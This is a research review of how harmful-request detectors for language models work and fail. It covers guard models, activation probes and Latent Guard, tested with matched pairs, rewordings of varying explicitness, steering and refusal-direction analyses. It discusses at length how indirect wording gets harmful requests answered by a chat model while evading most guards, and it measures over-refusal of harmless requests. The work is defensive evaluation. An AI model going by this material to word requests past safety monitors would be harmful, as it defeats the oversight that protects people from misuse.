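Schwarz's harmful training data came from AdvBench, which consists largely of commands, while most XSTest requests are questions. A probe that had learned to recognise AdvBench's sentence form would therefore give XSTest requests low scores, whatever words they contained. His word-count classifiers support this explanation, since they were trained on the same data and flagged only 4.8% and 0.8% of the XSTest requests, even though word counts can't represent what killing a Python process means. Some of Wang and colleagues' harmful collections consisted of questions, which could have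 the opposite effect.

The thresholds also differ. Wang and colleagues used an SVM, which places its boundary in the gap between the two classes, while Schwarz placed his near the bottom of the harmful scores. If nearly all Alpaca requests score below 2 and nearly all AdvBench requests score above 8, the SVM's boundary is around 5 and Schwarz's is around 8. An XSTest request that scores 6 is then a false alarm in Wang and colleagues' study and a correct pass in Schwarz's.

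Finally, Wang and colleagues' probes used only the last position of the last layer, while Schwarz's used an earlier layer and combined all positions. Combining positions may dilute the influence of how the sentence ends. The type of classifier probably matters less. Schwarz's own SVM, with his threshold, flagged no XSTest requests. When Wang and colleagues tried logistic regression and a small neural network on one model, both failed their edit test about as badly as their SVM.

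The low rates are not due to the models, because another detector that Schwarz built on three of the same five models flagged 63% to 70% of the harmless XSTest requests, close to what Wang and colleagues found. This detector reads activations while the model writes its answer and compares them with stored harmful and harmless examples. Yet on all three models it flagged fewer of the legitimate requests in the 70 pairs (46% to 74%) than the mean-difference probe did (81% to 99%). A detector's false-alarm rate on XSTest therefore poorly predicts how often it will flag legitimate requests about dangerous subjects.

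### How far to trust the pairs

Schwarz assigned all the labels himself, so he had OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol judge each of the 900 requests separately, without access to his labels or any scores. Its judgments matched his labels on 94.2% of the requests (97.3% of the harmful ones and 91.1% of the legitimate ones). Removing every pair in which a judgment directly contradicted a label left 432 pairs and changed no AUROC by more than 0.023. Mislabelled requests are therefore unlikely to explain the probes' failure, unless the model makes the same mistakes as Schwarz.

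The same judge rated each pair twice, once in each order, and found the same topic in 92.9% of these presentations but a similar form of request in only 72.1%. A classifier trained on the pairs could use differences in form to separate harmful requests from legitimate ones, which is another reason not to conclude from an AUROC of 0.99 that it recognizes purpose. These differences don't explain the poor results of the original probes, which had the same extra clues available.

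The study is a preprint, and Schwarz withholds the text of the pairs because some of it is sensitive, so outsiders cannot check how well they match. The main set is also small. The Llama probe's AUROC of 0.701, for example, has a 95% confidence interval of 0.648 to 0.761. Two of the models had been altered to remove refusals, but this is a smaller concern because probes on two of the three unaltered models also met all of his criteria.

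The false-alarm rates do not apply to ordinary traffic, because language models wrote the requests and all the legitimate ones are about subjects close to misuse. The rates are most relevant to people who send many requests like these, such as security researchers and content moderators.

### How to build and check such a test

Wording cues are hard to remove because anyone who writes the pairs, including a language model, has writing habits. Wu and Wei (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, tried to control these habits across 522,671 pairs. They started with harmful requests from 31 public sources. Claude rewrote each request in the style of an ordinary user and wrote a harmless twin that kept as many of its words as possible. The median pair differs by seven words.

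While Claude was writing, a program counted how often each word appeared in only the harmful or only the harmless half of a pair. Once a word's imbalance reached 30 pairs, the program listed it so that later pairs would use it on the other side. Some pairs use such a word in both halves. For example, both requests in one pair are about how people get cash out of an account, but the people do not own the account in the harmful version and jointly own it in the harmless one. The word "own" doesn't distinguish the two requests, so a detector has to use the words around it.

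The counting did not fully work. By the end, pairs with "never" in only the harmful half outnumbered pairs with it in only the harmless half by 13,896. Wu and Wei then edited many of the affected pairs, which reduced the difference to 7,377, or about 1.4% of all pairs. A difference this small is a weak clue by itself, but a classifier can combine many weak clues.

Their automatic checks may have introduced other cues that reveal the label. They rejected any pair whose harmful half contained words such as "illegal" or "scam", and any whose harmless half contained phrases about avoiding detection. These rules keep the harmful half from being too obvious and the harmless half from sounding suspicious. But each rule applies to only one half, so a banned word that appears in a request reveals its label.

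A separate check of each request by itself found at least one doubtful label in 5.26% of pairs, or about 27,500. Most of the doubtful cases were requests labelled harmful that seemed too mild or unclear. Wu and Wei kept all these pairs in the dataset but recorded the result for each pair, so other researchers can repeat an analysis without the doubtful ones, much as Schwarz did after his own audit.

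They also placed pairs inside emails, web pages and other material that an AI agent might read. Both halves of a pair always appear in the same surroundings, so a probe cannot learn to treat the email format as a sign of attack, which Fomin's probe apparently did.

How quickly a probe learns also indicates how difficult the pairs are. On some public datasets, Wu and Wei's probes came close to their best performance with only 32 labelled examples. On their own six datasets, which also cover tasks such as judging whether a statement is true, probes started near chance and improved with more labels, up to a million. Schwarz's classifiers reached an AUROC of at least 0.98 after training on about 112 requests. The models and probes differ, but such fast learning suggests that his pairs contain easier clues than those six datasets.

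The simplest safeguard is to train a word-count classifier on the same pairs as the probe, keeping both halves of each pair together when splitting the data. If the classifier reaches 0.95, as Schwarz's did, the pairs need revising before a high score from a probe trained on them is good evidence that the probe detects purpose. Testing on pairs by different authors would help to show whether the probe has learned one writer's habits, and a second person should label at least a sample without seeing the first person's labels. To test whether a detector is usable, its developer should then set the threshold on separate data and report both the harmful requests the detector misses and the legitimate ones it flags.

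## The same harmful request worded more or less openly

Schwarz's pairs change the requested action while keeping the topic and form much the same. The reverse test keeps the action and changes the wording. A detector that tracks what is being requested should give every wording about the same score.

Karne (2026), in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, ran this test on explicitness, meaning how openly a request states its aim, whatever that aim is. Researchers usually have a language model rate explicitness, so the result depends on the rating instructions. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (2026) uses a five-point scale for how obviously harmful a prompt looks from its wording alone, but under its instructions, the rater must also judge how a safety classifier would perceive the prompt. This rating can't do much to explain why classifiers miss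 a prompt, because it already includes a guess about whether they will.

Karne's ten-point scale measures only how openly the text names the harm. At the top are texts in which the sender states a malicious motive or admits that the act is illegal. The most explicit version of a request can therefore give more evidence of the sender's intent than less explicit versions, even though they all ask for the same thing.

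### Three versions of 647 requests

The 647 harmful requests come from HarmBench, StrongREJECT and Aegis2. Each request has an indirect, a direct and a blunt version. One version is the dataset's own wording, and a language model wrote the other two. The model wrote 633 of the 647 indirect versions. Karne began with 714 requests and dropped 67, including 29, mostly about biological harm, that the model refused to rewrite.

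Two Claude models checked the versions. Karne accepted a set only if both models judged that every version made the same request as the original, and if the average of the models' explicitness ratings rose by at least two points at each step. The final averages were 3.3, 6.2 and 9.1 out of 10.

Two people then checked 100 sets without knowing which version was which. One judged that all three versions made the same request in 97% of sets and the other in 100%. They picked the indirect version as the least explicit in 88% and 83% of sets, but ranked all three in the intended order in only 38% and 33%, where guessing would give 17%. They mostly differed from the intended order by ranking the direct version as more explicit than the blunt one. Comparisons between the indirect version and the other two are therefore more reliable than comparisons between the direct and blunt versions.

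The indirect versions are also longer, with a median of 46 tokens, compared with 20 for the direct versions and 32 for the blunt ones. Length alone can't explain a score that rises from indirect to direct to blunt, because the direct versions are the shortest.

### Is an indirect request a milder one?

Karne sent every version eight times to Gemma-4-31B, an open model from Google, and counted a request as answered if at least one reply gave the help requested. The model answered 12 of the 647 blunt requests, 71 of the direct ones and 340 of the indirect ones. For 344 requests, it refused the blunt version all eight times but answered a less explicit one.

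Karne tested whether an indirect request is simply milder, in which case the model would be right to answer it and a detector right to let it through. The test graded each reply against the original request instead of the version the model had received. For 297 of the 344 requests (86%), two automated graders both rated at least one reply harmful. Two people also rated 200 of the replies, without being told that the model might have received a different wording. One found that all 198 replies they rated gave what the original request asked for in a usable form, and the other found the same for 194 of 200.

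This answers the objection for most of the requests. If a reply to the indirect version also satisfies the blunt one, both versions are requests for the same help. A reader may still be less sure of the sender's intent in the indirect version, but that is separate from what help is requested.

### What the detectors caught

Karne tested seven detectors. Four are guard models: Llama Guard 3, Qwen3Guard, WildGuard and gpt-oss-safeguard. The last is much larger than the others and reasons about a written policy before giving its verdict. Two are probes on Gemma's activations. One uses only the last position of the request, and the other, the attention probe, learns how much weight to give each position. The seventh is Latent Guard, which compares a request's activations with the averages for harmful and harmless examples. Karne set each detector's threshold to flag 1% of 10,000 ordinary opening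 messages from WildChat and kept it fixed for all three versions.

| Detector | Flagged, indirect | Flagged, direct | Flagged, blunt | Detected, indirect and refused | Detected, indirect and answered | AUROC, indirect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 15% | 77% | 94% | 26% | 4% | 0.70 |
| Qwen3Guard | 40% | 89% | 99% | 55% | 26% | 0.85 |
| WildGuard | 54% | 88% | 99% | 63% | 47% | 0.96 |
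| gpt-oss-safeguard | 59% | 74% | 76% | 63% | 55% | 0.86 |
| Linear probe | 43% | 79% | 94% | 67% | 21% | 0.91 |
| Attention probe | 45% | 94% | 99% | 71% | 22% | 0.92 |
| Latent Guard | 44% | 72% | 87% | 66% | 24% | 0.83 |

Every detector flagged more requests as the wording became more explicit. The figures for gpt-oss-safeguard vary least with wording, but they are the noisiest. Its scores bunch so close to the maximum that between 17% and 25% of its verdicts changed from one run to the next. Karne reports the majority verdict from three runs.

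At the indirect level, detection rates were 1.1 to 6.4 times as high for requests that Gemma refused as for requests it answered. Catching a request that the model would have refused anyway adds little, so the detection rate on answered requests matters more. Of the 344 requests that Gemma answered in this wording but refused in a blunter one, the best detector missed 153 and the worst missed 321.

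The ratio compares different requests at the same level, so wording may not be its only cause. Gemma may have answered the less serious requests, and the detectors may have scored those lower because they were less serious. Karne therefore divided the requests into eight categories of harm. With the four guard models combined, the ratio was above one in every category, from 1.13 to 1.88. Requests within a category can still differ in seriousness. The flag rates at the three levels are better evidence that wording matters, because they compare the same requests worded differently.

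The ratio also depends on the threshold. For the attention probe, it fell from 3.2 at a 1% false-alarm rate to 1.3 at 10%. Karne also set thresholds on another collection of real conversations, LMSYS-Chat-1M. Keeping the false-alarm rate at 1% there required stricter thresholds, and the same probe's ratio rose to 11.3. The ratio stayed above one for every detector at every threshold tested, but a figure such as 6.4 applies only to the threshold at which it was measured.

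Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026), in *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour*, found the same pattern with other reworded requests and 15 models. In their test, Llama Guard 3 caught refused requests 4.2 times as often as answered ones, compared with 6.4 times in Karne's test. They used a much looser standard for answers, counting any reply that contained none of a list of refusal phrases. In an audit of 135 such replies to harmful requests, only 13 gave harmful help.

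They also measured how much a detector adds to the model's own refusals. The median model refused 32% of the harmful requests and 4.5% of the harmless ones. With its threshold set to flag as many harmless requests as each model refused, Llama Guard 3 caught a median of 39.5% of the harmful requests. Karne's explanation is that explicit wording makes a request more likely to be both detected and refused. Mishra and colleagues accept this for detectors that use activations from the end of the request, but reject it for detectors that use activations from just before the reply, which largely reflect the model's decision to refuse.

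### Why AUROC hides the misses

WildGuard had an AUROC of 0.96 on the indirect requests but missed more than half of those Gemma answered. If every harmful request scored higher than 97% of ordinary chats and lower than the other 3%, the AUROC would be 0.97. But a threshold that flags 1% of ordinary chats would be above every harmful request's score, so the detector would catch none of them. AUROC also combines the requests the model refuses with those it answers, so high scores for the first group can hide low scores for the second.

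*From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) reports a milder case of the same problem in activation monitors for AI agents. A monitor with an AUROC of 0.957 detected only 64% of its targets at a threshold meant to keep false alarms within 5%, and 74% at one meant for 10%.

Lowering the threshold catches many of the missed requests. At a 10% false-alarm rate, WildGuard missed 39 of the 344 requests, down from 177, but Llama Guard 3 still missed 272. Most services also could not tolerate false alarms on a tenth of ordinary messages.

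### Why combining detectors helps little

An operator might run two detectors and block a request if either one flags it. With each detector set to a 1% false-alarm rate, the best pair missed 108 of the 344 requests, compared with 153 for gpt-oss-safeguard, the best single detector. However, the pair's combined false-alarm rate was 1.8%, and at that rate gpt-oss-safeguard alone missed only 116. When the combined rate was held to 1%, the best pair missed 163, slightly more than gpt-oss-safeguard. All seven detectors together missed 184. Averaging two detectors' rankings worked better than the best single detector for only one of the 21 pairs, which missed 133.

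Karne attributes this to a shared blind spot, and 15 of the 21 pairs missed the same requests more often than chance would predict. For the best pair, the limit on false alarms seems to matter more than the shared blind spot. Each detector needs a stricter threshold to keep the pair's combined false alarms within the limit. Even if their misses at those thresholds had been unrelated, the pair would have missed about 149 requests, hardly fewer than the 153 that gpt-oss-safeguard missed alone.

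### Changing the activations and leaving the text alone

Rewording a request changes many things at once, so the flag rates can't show by themselves that explicitness causes the change in verdict. Karne therefore used steering on Qwen3Guard. The explicitness direction is the average change in the guard's activations between the indirect and the blunt version of a request. Karne computed it from half of the requests at eight layers, then added it to the activations of the answered indirect requests in the other half:

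$$h'=h+\alpha\,s\,e$$

Here h is the original activation, e is the explicitness direction scaled to length 1, and s is the average distance between the two versions. Setting α = 1 moves the activations as far as rewording the request bluntly typically would, without changing the text.

Karne ran three controls. The first removed the part of the direction that lies along the guard's harmfulness direction. The second used a direction derived from 450 harmless WildChat requests, also in three versions. The third used a random direction of the same length. The table shows the share of answered indirect requests that the guard flagged.

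| Strength (α) | Explicitness direction | Harm component removed | Fitted on harmless requests | Random direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 26% | 26% | 26% | 26% |
| 0.1 | 42% | 35% | 37% | 27% |
| 0.2 | 57% | 40% | 47% | 28% |
| 0.5 | 91% | 57% | 70% | 28% |
| 1 | 100% | 85% | 96% | 26% |

The random direction had almost no effect, so the guard does not simply flag any request whose activations have moved. The result for the direction fitted on harmful requests is not conclusive by itself, because the guard flags nearly all of the blunt versions and fewer than half of the indirect ones. The average difference between them may therefore include the guard's own verdict. Removing the harm component partly addresses this problem. About half of the effect remained at moderate strengths, but a guard can represent harm in more than one direction, so the removal may have missed some of it.

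The direction derived from harmless requests is the most informative control, because those requests contain no harm for it to reflect. This direction still raised the flag rate to 96%. It also raised Qwen3Guard's internal harm score slightly more than the original direction did, which suggests that the guard's representations of harm and blunt wording overlap.

What Karne calls explicitness may include other differences between the versions, such as length or the writing habits of the model that wrote them. The second control does not rule these out, because the harmless versions differ in the same ways. Steering harmless requests too would show whether bluntness raises the guard's score for all requests or mainly for those that are already suspicious. The experiment covers only one guard model.

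### Training on all three versions

If a guard's score depends on explicitness, training it to give every version of a request the same label should weaken that dependence. Karne fine-tuned Qwen3Guard on 450 of the requests, kept the other 197 for testing, and reset the threshold after each training run to give a 1% false-alarm rate. Gemma had answered the indirect version of 105 of the test requests. The last column of the table shows the average detection rate over 24 other collections of harmful requests.

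| Training data | Answered indirect requests detected | False alarms, indirect harmless requests | False alarms, XSTest | Detected in other collections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original guard) | 24% | 1% | 0% | 44% |
| Harmful requests in original wording | 42% | 0% | 14% | 46% |
| The same, plus OR-Bench | 4% | 0% | 10% | 33% |
| Harmful requests in three versions | 98% | 16% | 11% | 64% |
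| Harmful and harmless requests in three versions | 89% | 1% | 9% | 55% |
| The same, plus OR-Bench | 91% | 2% | 8% | 44% |
| Harmful and harmless requests in three versions, plus matched alarming words and a penalty | 88% | 1% | 5% | 52% |

Training on three versions of the harmful requests raised detection from 24% to 98%, but the guard also began to flag 16% of harmless requests with indirect wording. Every deliberately indirect request in this training data was harmful, so the guard could treat indirectness itself as a sign of harm. Adding three versions of harmless requests removed most of these false alarms and left detection at 89%. The original guard detected only 68% even when its threshold was loosened to a 10% false-alarm rate on ordinary chats.

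Alarming words caused most of the remaining false alarms. Training on harmful requests in their original wording had already raised false alarms on XSTest from 0.4% to 14%, because few of the harmless examples contained such words. The usual remedy is to add hard negatives, harmless examples that closely resemble harmful ones. Karne added 1,350 from OR-Bench to the training data that contained three versions of harmful and harmless requests. False alarms on XSTest fell by only about one percentage point, while detection in the other collections dropped from 55% to 44%. On requests accompanied by a persuasive argument, detection fell from 36% to under 4%.

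According to Karne, the guard learned to treat indirect requests as safe, even harmful ones, because OR-Bench consists of indirect requests on sensitive subjects that are all labelled safe. When the training data included only the original wording of each harmful request, little in it contradicted this lesson, and detection of answered requests fell to 4%. When the data included three versions of each harmful request, detection on the test set stayed at 91%. However, the same language model wrote the indirect requests in the training and test sets, so the guard may have learned to distinguish that model's style from OR-Bench's. That would explain why detection got worse mainly on the other collections.

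Training on harmless lookalikes sometimes helps rather than hurts. It helped Kale and Vishwanath's prompt-injection probes, where the harmless texts had the same format as the attacks in the training data. Xue and colleagues found that 248 harmless examples derived from the harmful training requests did more to prevent over-refusal than about 22,000 Alpaca instructions. In both cases the harmless training examples matched the harmful ones, so the features they shared could no longer predict the label.

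The last recipe in the table follows the same principle. It adds three versions of 450 harmless requests that contain alarming words, along with a penalty for changing the guard's original scores on harmless examples. False alarms on XSTest fell to 5%, and detection of answered requests was 88%, about the same as before. But detection of requests with a persuasive argument fell from 36% to 23%. The approach also worked on Llama Guard 3. The last recipe raised its detection rate from 5% to 90%, but its false-alarm rate on XSTest was 13%.

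These tests do not measure whether the retrained guards can tell a harmful request from legitimate work on the same subject. Most of the harmless examples are ordinary chats, and XSTest's requests are much more obviously harmless than a security researcher's. A guard could stop reacting to how explicitly a request is worded and still react to its topic. Running the guards on matched pairs like Schwarz's would test for that.

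### Guard verdicts on ordinary paraphrases

Karne's rewordings all move along one scale. In *Guarding the Meaning*, Pinneri and Louizos (2025) tested how much a guard's verdict changes under ordinary paraphrase, which has no particular direction. They reworded model replies instead of users' requests, and measured how often at least one paraphrase of a reply received the opposite label. One guard gave two differently worded polite refusals safety scores of 0.98 and 0.41 out of 1.

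The test covered six guards from three families. Paraphrasing changed the label in fewer than 1% of cases when a guard was confident that the original reply was safe, and in between 36% and 75% of cases when it was confident that the reply was unsafe. Some of these percentages are round numbers (50%, 60% and 75%), which suggests that there were few confidently unsafe replies. The measure also counts a reply if any paraphrase changes its label, so it would rise with the number of paraphrases even if the guard stayed the same.

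Some of the changes may also have been correct, because some paraphrases may have altered the meaning. The same small language model wrote the paraphrases and checked that they kept the meaning. On a standard set of sentence pairs, only 64% of the pairs it accepted as equivalent met the researchers' threshold for human similarity ratings, though this share rose when only its most confident judgments were accepted. Karne's versions had a stronger check, because people compared them too.

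Pinneri and Louizos also trained the guards to be more consistent, without using any safety labels. For each group of paraphrases they computed a target score and penalised the guard for the average distance of its scores from that target:

$$L=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}|p_i-\hat p|$$

Here p_i is the safety score for paraphrase i, and p̂ is the target. Using the average score as the target can train the guard to accept harmful replies. If four paraphrases of a harmful reply score 0.30, 0.35, 0.40 and 0.98, their average is about 0.51, so the guard learns to classify all four as safe. In Pinneri and Louizos's tests, averaging made the guards more consistent, but partly by raising safety scores in general, and accuracy fell. They therefore chose the target based on how the scores were distributed. When a few paraphrases score much safer than the rest, as in this example, the target is the 25th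 percentile, which is about 0.34 here.

With this target, the rate of changed labels, averaged over the three confidence ranges, fell by 45% to 81%, depending on the guard. Accuracy on a separate human-labeled test rose by one to three points for five of the six guards and barely changed for the sixth. The gains carried over only partly to unfamiliar styles such as legal language and pirate talk. In those styles, confidently unsafe verdicts changed less often for all six guards, but confidently safe verdicts changed more often for three.

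## Whether models judge harm separately from deciding to refuse

Latent Guard and the two probes in Karne's test use the activations of the model that will answer the request. Chat models have learned to refuse harmful requests, so these detectors may only be predicting whether the model will refuse. If so, they depend on the same surface cues as the refusal. They will flag a harmless request that the model refuses because of one alarming word, and miss a harmful request that the model answers because of its indirect wording.

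Models refuse harmful requests and answer harmless ones most of the time, so a detector could achieve a high detection rate by tracking either harm or refusal. To tell which one it tracks, we can test it on the model's mistakes, where the model refuses a harmless request or answers a harmful one.

### Before and after the template

A chat model receives each message inside a template, a set of fixed markers that show where the message ends and where the reply should begin. Activations at the last token of the instruction and the last token of the template can both reflect the whole request, because no part of it comes after either token. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) examined whether the two positions hold different information in three chat models with 7 or 8 billion parameters (Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2).

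For each layer and position, researchers averaged the model's activations separately for harmful requests it had refused and harmless requests it had answered. They then used cosine similarity to see which average was closer to the activations for the model's mistakes, which were harmful requests it had answered and harmless requests it had refused.

| The model's mistakes | Closer at the end of the instruction to | Closer just before the reply to |
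|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests it answered | Refused harmful requests | Answered harmless requests |
| Harmless requests it refused | Answered harmless requests | Refused harmful requests |

The activations at the end of the instruction therefore seem to group requests by harm, while those just before the reply group them by whether the model is about to refuse. In Llama 2, the grouping by refusal appeared only in the later layers.

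One part of this evidence is weaker than it looks, because many of the harmful requests counted as answered in the first comparison had probably not been answered. To find harmful requests that a model accepts, Zhao and colleagues removed the template markers that follow the instruction. Refusals of AdvBench requests fell from between 96% and 100% to between 59% and 85%. Mishra and colleagues repeated this on 18 models and found that most of the drop came from replies that no longer made sense. On Llama 3, the number of harmful requests counted as accepted rose from 39 to 226, but the share that received real compliance fell from 88% to 10%, or from about 34 requests to about 23.

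The grouping by harm at the end of the instruction could also arise because wrongly refused or accepted requests share sentence forms with other requests from the same collection. The refused harmless requests came from XSTest, as did some of the answered harmless ones. The refused harmful requests came from AdvBench and JailbreakBench, a set of 100 harmful goals, as did some of the harmful requests counted as accepted. A shared source can't easily explain why the pattern reverses just before the reply, so the difference between the two positions is better evidence than the grouping at either one.

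### The inverted question

Zhao and colleagues also computed two directions from differences in mean activations. The harmfulness direction runs from harmless to harmful requests, measured at the end of the instruction, and the refusal direction runs from answered to refused requests, measured just before the reply. Adding either direction to the activations of harmless requests made the models refuse. At the most effective layer of Llama 3, the harmfulness direction made the model refuse 94% of harmless requests, and the refusal direction made it refuse all of them. The harmfulness direction had a much weaker effect on the other two models.

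A refusal alone doesn't show whether steering changed the model's judgment of the request or only made it refuse. Zhao and colleagues therefore followed each request with a question about whether it could cause harm, and told the model to answer "Certainly" if it could and "No" otherwise. With this question, a harmful request calls for an agreeable answer instead of a refusal.

| Request | Steering | Usual answer |
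|---|---|---|
| Harmless | None | "No" |
| Harmless | Towards harmfulness | Shifts to "Certainly" |
| Harmless | Towards refusal | Stays "No" |
| Harmful | None | "Certainly" |
| Harmful | Away from harmfulness | Shifts to "No" |
| Harmful | Away from refusal | Stays "Certainly" |

Steering a harmless request along the harmfulness direction made the model answer "Certainly", which meant that the request was harmful. Steering it along the refusal direction pushed the model towards "No", even where "No" meant that the request was safe. If both directions represented a judgment of harm, both should have produced "Certainly". Zhao and colleagues show these effects in most detail for Qwen2 and report similar results for the other models and other wordings of the question.

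This is their best evidence that the judgment and the refusal are separate, but it leaves open what the judgment depends on. The harmfulness direction is a difference between two collections of requests, so it also includes any differences in vocabulary and sentence form. Steering along it may make a harmless request resemble an openly criminal one, which would explain why the model answers that the request could cause harm. Karne's experiment makes this plausible, because a direction for blunt wording, fitted only on harmless requests, also raised a guard's harm score. Zhao and colleagues could check by repeating the inverted question with a direction fitted on two sets of harmless requests, one in AdvBench's style.

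Zhao and colleagues' results for separate kinds of harm raise a similar doubt. On Qwen2, the harmfulness direction for hate, harassment and violence had an average cosine similarity of 0.6 with the directions for other categories, compared with 0.89 for the corresponding refusal directions. They take this to mean that models have a finer understanding of different risks. But the dataset they used sorts only harmful requests into categories. Without harmless requests on the same subjects to subtract, each direction would contain the topic as well as the harm, and the differences in topic would also make the directions differ.

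### Latent Guard

To turn the harmfulness signal into a detector, Zhao and colleagues compare a new request with the harmful and harmless averages at the end of the instruction and combine the results from all L layers:

$$\Delta(x)=\frac{1}{L}\sum_{l=1}^{L}\left[\cos(h_l,\mu_l^{\text{harmful}})-\cos(h_l,\mu_l^{\text{harmless}})\right]$$

Here h_l is the request's activation at layer l. Suppose a model has only two layers. At the first, the request has a cosine of 0.8 with the harmful average and 0.6 with the harmless average. At the second, the cosines are 0.5 and 0.6. The differences are 0.2 and −0.1, and the score is their average, 0.05. Latent Guard flags the request because the score is positive. The method needs about 100 examples of each kind and adds almost no computation, since the model computes the activations anyway.

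The table shows how often Latent Guard and Llama Guard 3 classified a request correctly when the chat model had made a mistake. The persuasive requests are harmful ones worded persuasively enough that the model complied.

| Chat model | Detector | Persuasive harmful requests | Other harmful requests answered | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | Latent Guard | 41.6% | 93.9% | 100% |
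| Llama 2 | Llama Guard 3 | 0% | 45.5% | 84.4% |
| Llama 3 | Latent Guard | 65.0% | 59.3% | 78.5% |
| Llama 3 | Llama Guard 3 | 6.8% | 37.3% | 50.0% |
| Qwen2 | Latent Guard | 75.0% | 54.6% | 91.6% |
| Qwen2 | Llama Guard 3 | 17.8% | 59.4% | 50.0% |

These figures show that Latent Guard's verdict can differ from its own model's decision to answer or refuse. They are a poor guide to how the two detectors compare, because the examples and test requests came from the same sources. Zhao and colleagues took the harmless examples and the refused harmless test requests from XSTest, and the harmful examples and the answered harmful test requests from SORRY-Bench, a collection of harmful requests in 44 classes. They acknowledge that Latent Guard can fail on requests from other sources.

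Llama Guard 3 did better than Latent Guard in later comparisons. On a shared test set, Llorente-Saguer measured an AUROC of 0.994 for Llama Guard 3 and 0.959 for Latent Guard. At a 1% false-alarm rate, Llama Guard 3 detected 93.2% of harmful requests and Latent Guard detected 57.6%. On reworded requests, Mishra and colleagues found that Llama Guard 3 outperformed the original Latent Guard with all 15 models they tested.

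Zhao and colleagues also trained the chat models on 50 to 400 harmful requests with compliant answers. The models began to comply with other harmful requests, but their harmfulness scores hardly changed. A detector that uses these scores may therefore still work after users fine-tune the model. The result is weaker evidence that models judge harm separately from deciding to refuse, because they report similar results for the refusal representation.

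### Detection in models that do not refuse

If detection depended on the refusal mechanism, it should get worse in a model without one. Llorente-Saguer tested this on 12 models with 0.5 to 1.3 billion parameters. The models come from four families, each with a base version without instruction training, a chat version, and a copy of the chat version that other developers had altered to remove refusals.

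His best method starts from the mean difference between AdvBench and Alpaca requests, then adjusts that direction so that harmful examples score above harmless ones as often as possible. It detected about 80% of harmful requests at a 1% false-alarm rate. Each altered model's AUROC was within 0.003 of its chat version's. Base versions did nearly as well, and AUROCs for the three versions of a family never differed by more than 0.013.

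This is good evidence that the detector doesn't need a refusal mechanism, but it doesn't show that the detector tracks the requested action, because a word-count classifier doesn't need one either. Llorente-Saguer's method separated AdvBench from XSTest with an average AUROC of 0.998, and Schwarz's word and character counts did almost as well on the same two collections. When Schwarz applied a similar direction to matched pairs, it did much worse.

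### No single harmfulness direction

Llorente-Saguer took one direction from the largest values across positions and another from the last template position, where researchers usually look for the refusal direction. The two were about 73 degrees apart, a cosine of about 0.29. That is more overlap than two random directions would normally have in a space of a thousand dimensions, but most of each direction is still at right angles to the other. Yet when he applied each direction to the activations that the other method extracts, the AUROC was between 0.91 and 0.99.

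He then removed the last-position direction from the activations and fitted new directions on what was left. AUROC fell by 0.19 to 0.40 at the last position but changed by at most 0.02 with the method that takes the largest values. Removing the direction that one method finds can therefore remove much of that method's signal while barely affecting the other's.

Zhao and colleagues' harmfulness and refusal directions had a cosine of only about 0.1 on Llama 2, which they cite as a sign that the two work differently. But they took the directions from different positions, and Llorente-Saguer found a low cosine between two directions he fitted on the same harmful and harmless labels. A low cosine can therefore come from the choice of position as well as from a difference in meaning. The inverted question is much better evidence because it measures what each direction does.

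A harmfulness direction can also change when a developer trains a model further. In the Gemma-3 family, the directions for the base and chat versions were 73 degrees apart. When applied to the chat version, the base version's direction detected 17.5% of harmful requests at a 1% false-alarm rate, compared with 75.1% for the chat version's own direction. The signal was still there, but an operator who kept the old direction after the update would have missed most harmful requests. Anyone making a claim about a harmfulness direction therefore has to specify the model version, the layer, the position and the examples used to find it.

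### Judgment and plan

Mishra and colleagues treat a detector's score as a mixture of two signals:

$$s(x)=a\,J(x)+b\,P(x)+\varepsilon$$

J is a judgment of the request, based on features such as its topic, the act it asks for and its context. P represents the model's plan and rises with the model's probability of refusing, and ε is whatever else affects the score. The weights a and b show how much each signal contributes. Nobody can calculate them from the score alone, because P depends on many of the same features as J.

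The distinction between judging harm and deciding to refuse matters even when a detector that reads the model's plan identifies harm well. Suppose a model has a 45% chance of refusing a harmful request and happens to answer it. The detector may still flag the request, which improves on the model's own behaviour. But if the model is entirely willing to answer, the detector will find nothing in the plan to flag.

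Mishra and colleagues tell the signals apart by comparing models that disagree. For models A and B, they take only the requests that one refuses and the other answers. They calculate π_A, the AUROC with which A's detector predicts A's refusals, and π_B, the same for B. The disagreement statistic is

$$\Pi=\pi_A+\pi_B-1$$

In this invented example, the two models disagree on four requests:

| Request | Refused by | Score shared by both models | Score from A | Score from B |
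|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| 2 | A | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| 3 | B | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| 4 | B | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.6 |

With the shared score, a request that A refused scores higher than one it answered in three of the four comparisons, so π_A is 0.75. The order is reversed for B, so π_B is 0.25 and Π is 0. A shared score always gives a Π of 0 here, because every request that A refused is one that B answered. With separate scores, π_A is 1 and π_B is 0.75, so Π is 0.75 and each model's score contains information about that model's decisions.

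In practice, even a direct measure of a model's plan to refuse has a Π well below 1. Mishra and colleagues calculated the probability that each model would begin its reply with a typical refusal word, and this had a Π of 0.45 to 0.49. A Π near zero can also mislead, because if all the models plan to refuse the same requests for the same superficial reason, that shared part of their plans cancels out just as a shared judgment would.

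They tested 15 chat models of up to 32 billion parameters from four developers. They built 38 detectors from the models' activations, 19 at each of two positions, by varying the method and the training data. The detectors included Latent Guard, linear probes, small neural networks and directions designed to capture refusal. The table gives median results for the original Latent Guard recipe.

| Measure | End of the instruction | Just before the reply |
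|---|---|---|
| AUROC for the model's own refusals of harmful requests | 0.71 | 0.90 |
| The same, among requests that equally many other models refuse | 0.59 | 0.76 |
| Disagreement statistic Π | 0.04 | 0.23 |
| AUROC for harm, reworded requests | 0.62 | 0.78 |
| Harmful reworded requests detected | 23% | 44% |

The results in the first three rows come from 1,048 ordinary requests and support the separation that Zhao and colleagues reported. At the end of the instruction, the score predicts a model's refusals mainly because most models tend to refuse certain requests. A TF-IDF classifier, which has no access to the model, also predicts refusals of harmful requests better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.62. Just before the reply, much of the link between the score and refusals is specific to the model.

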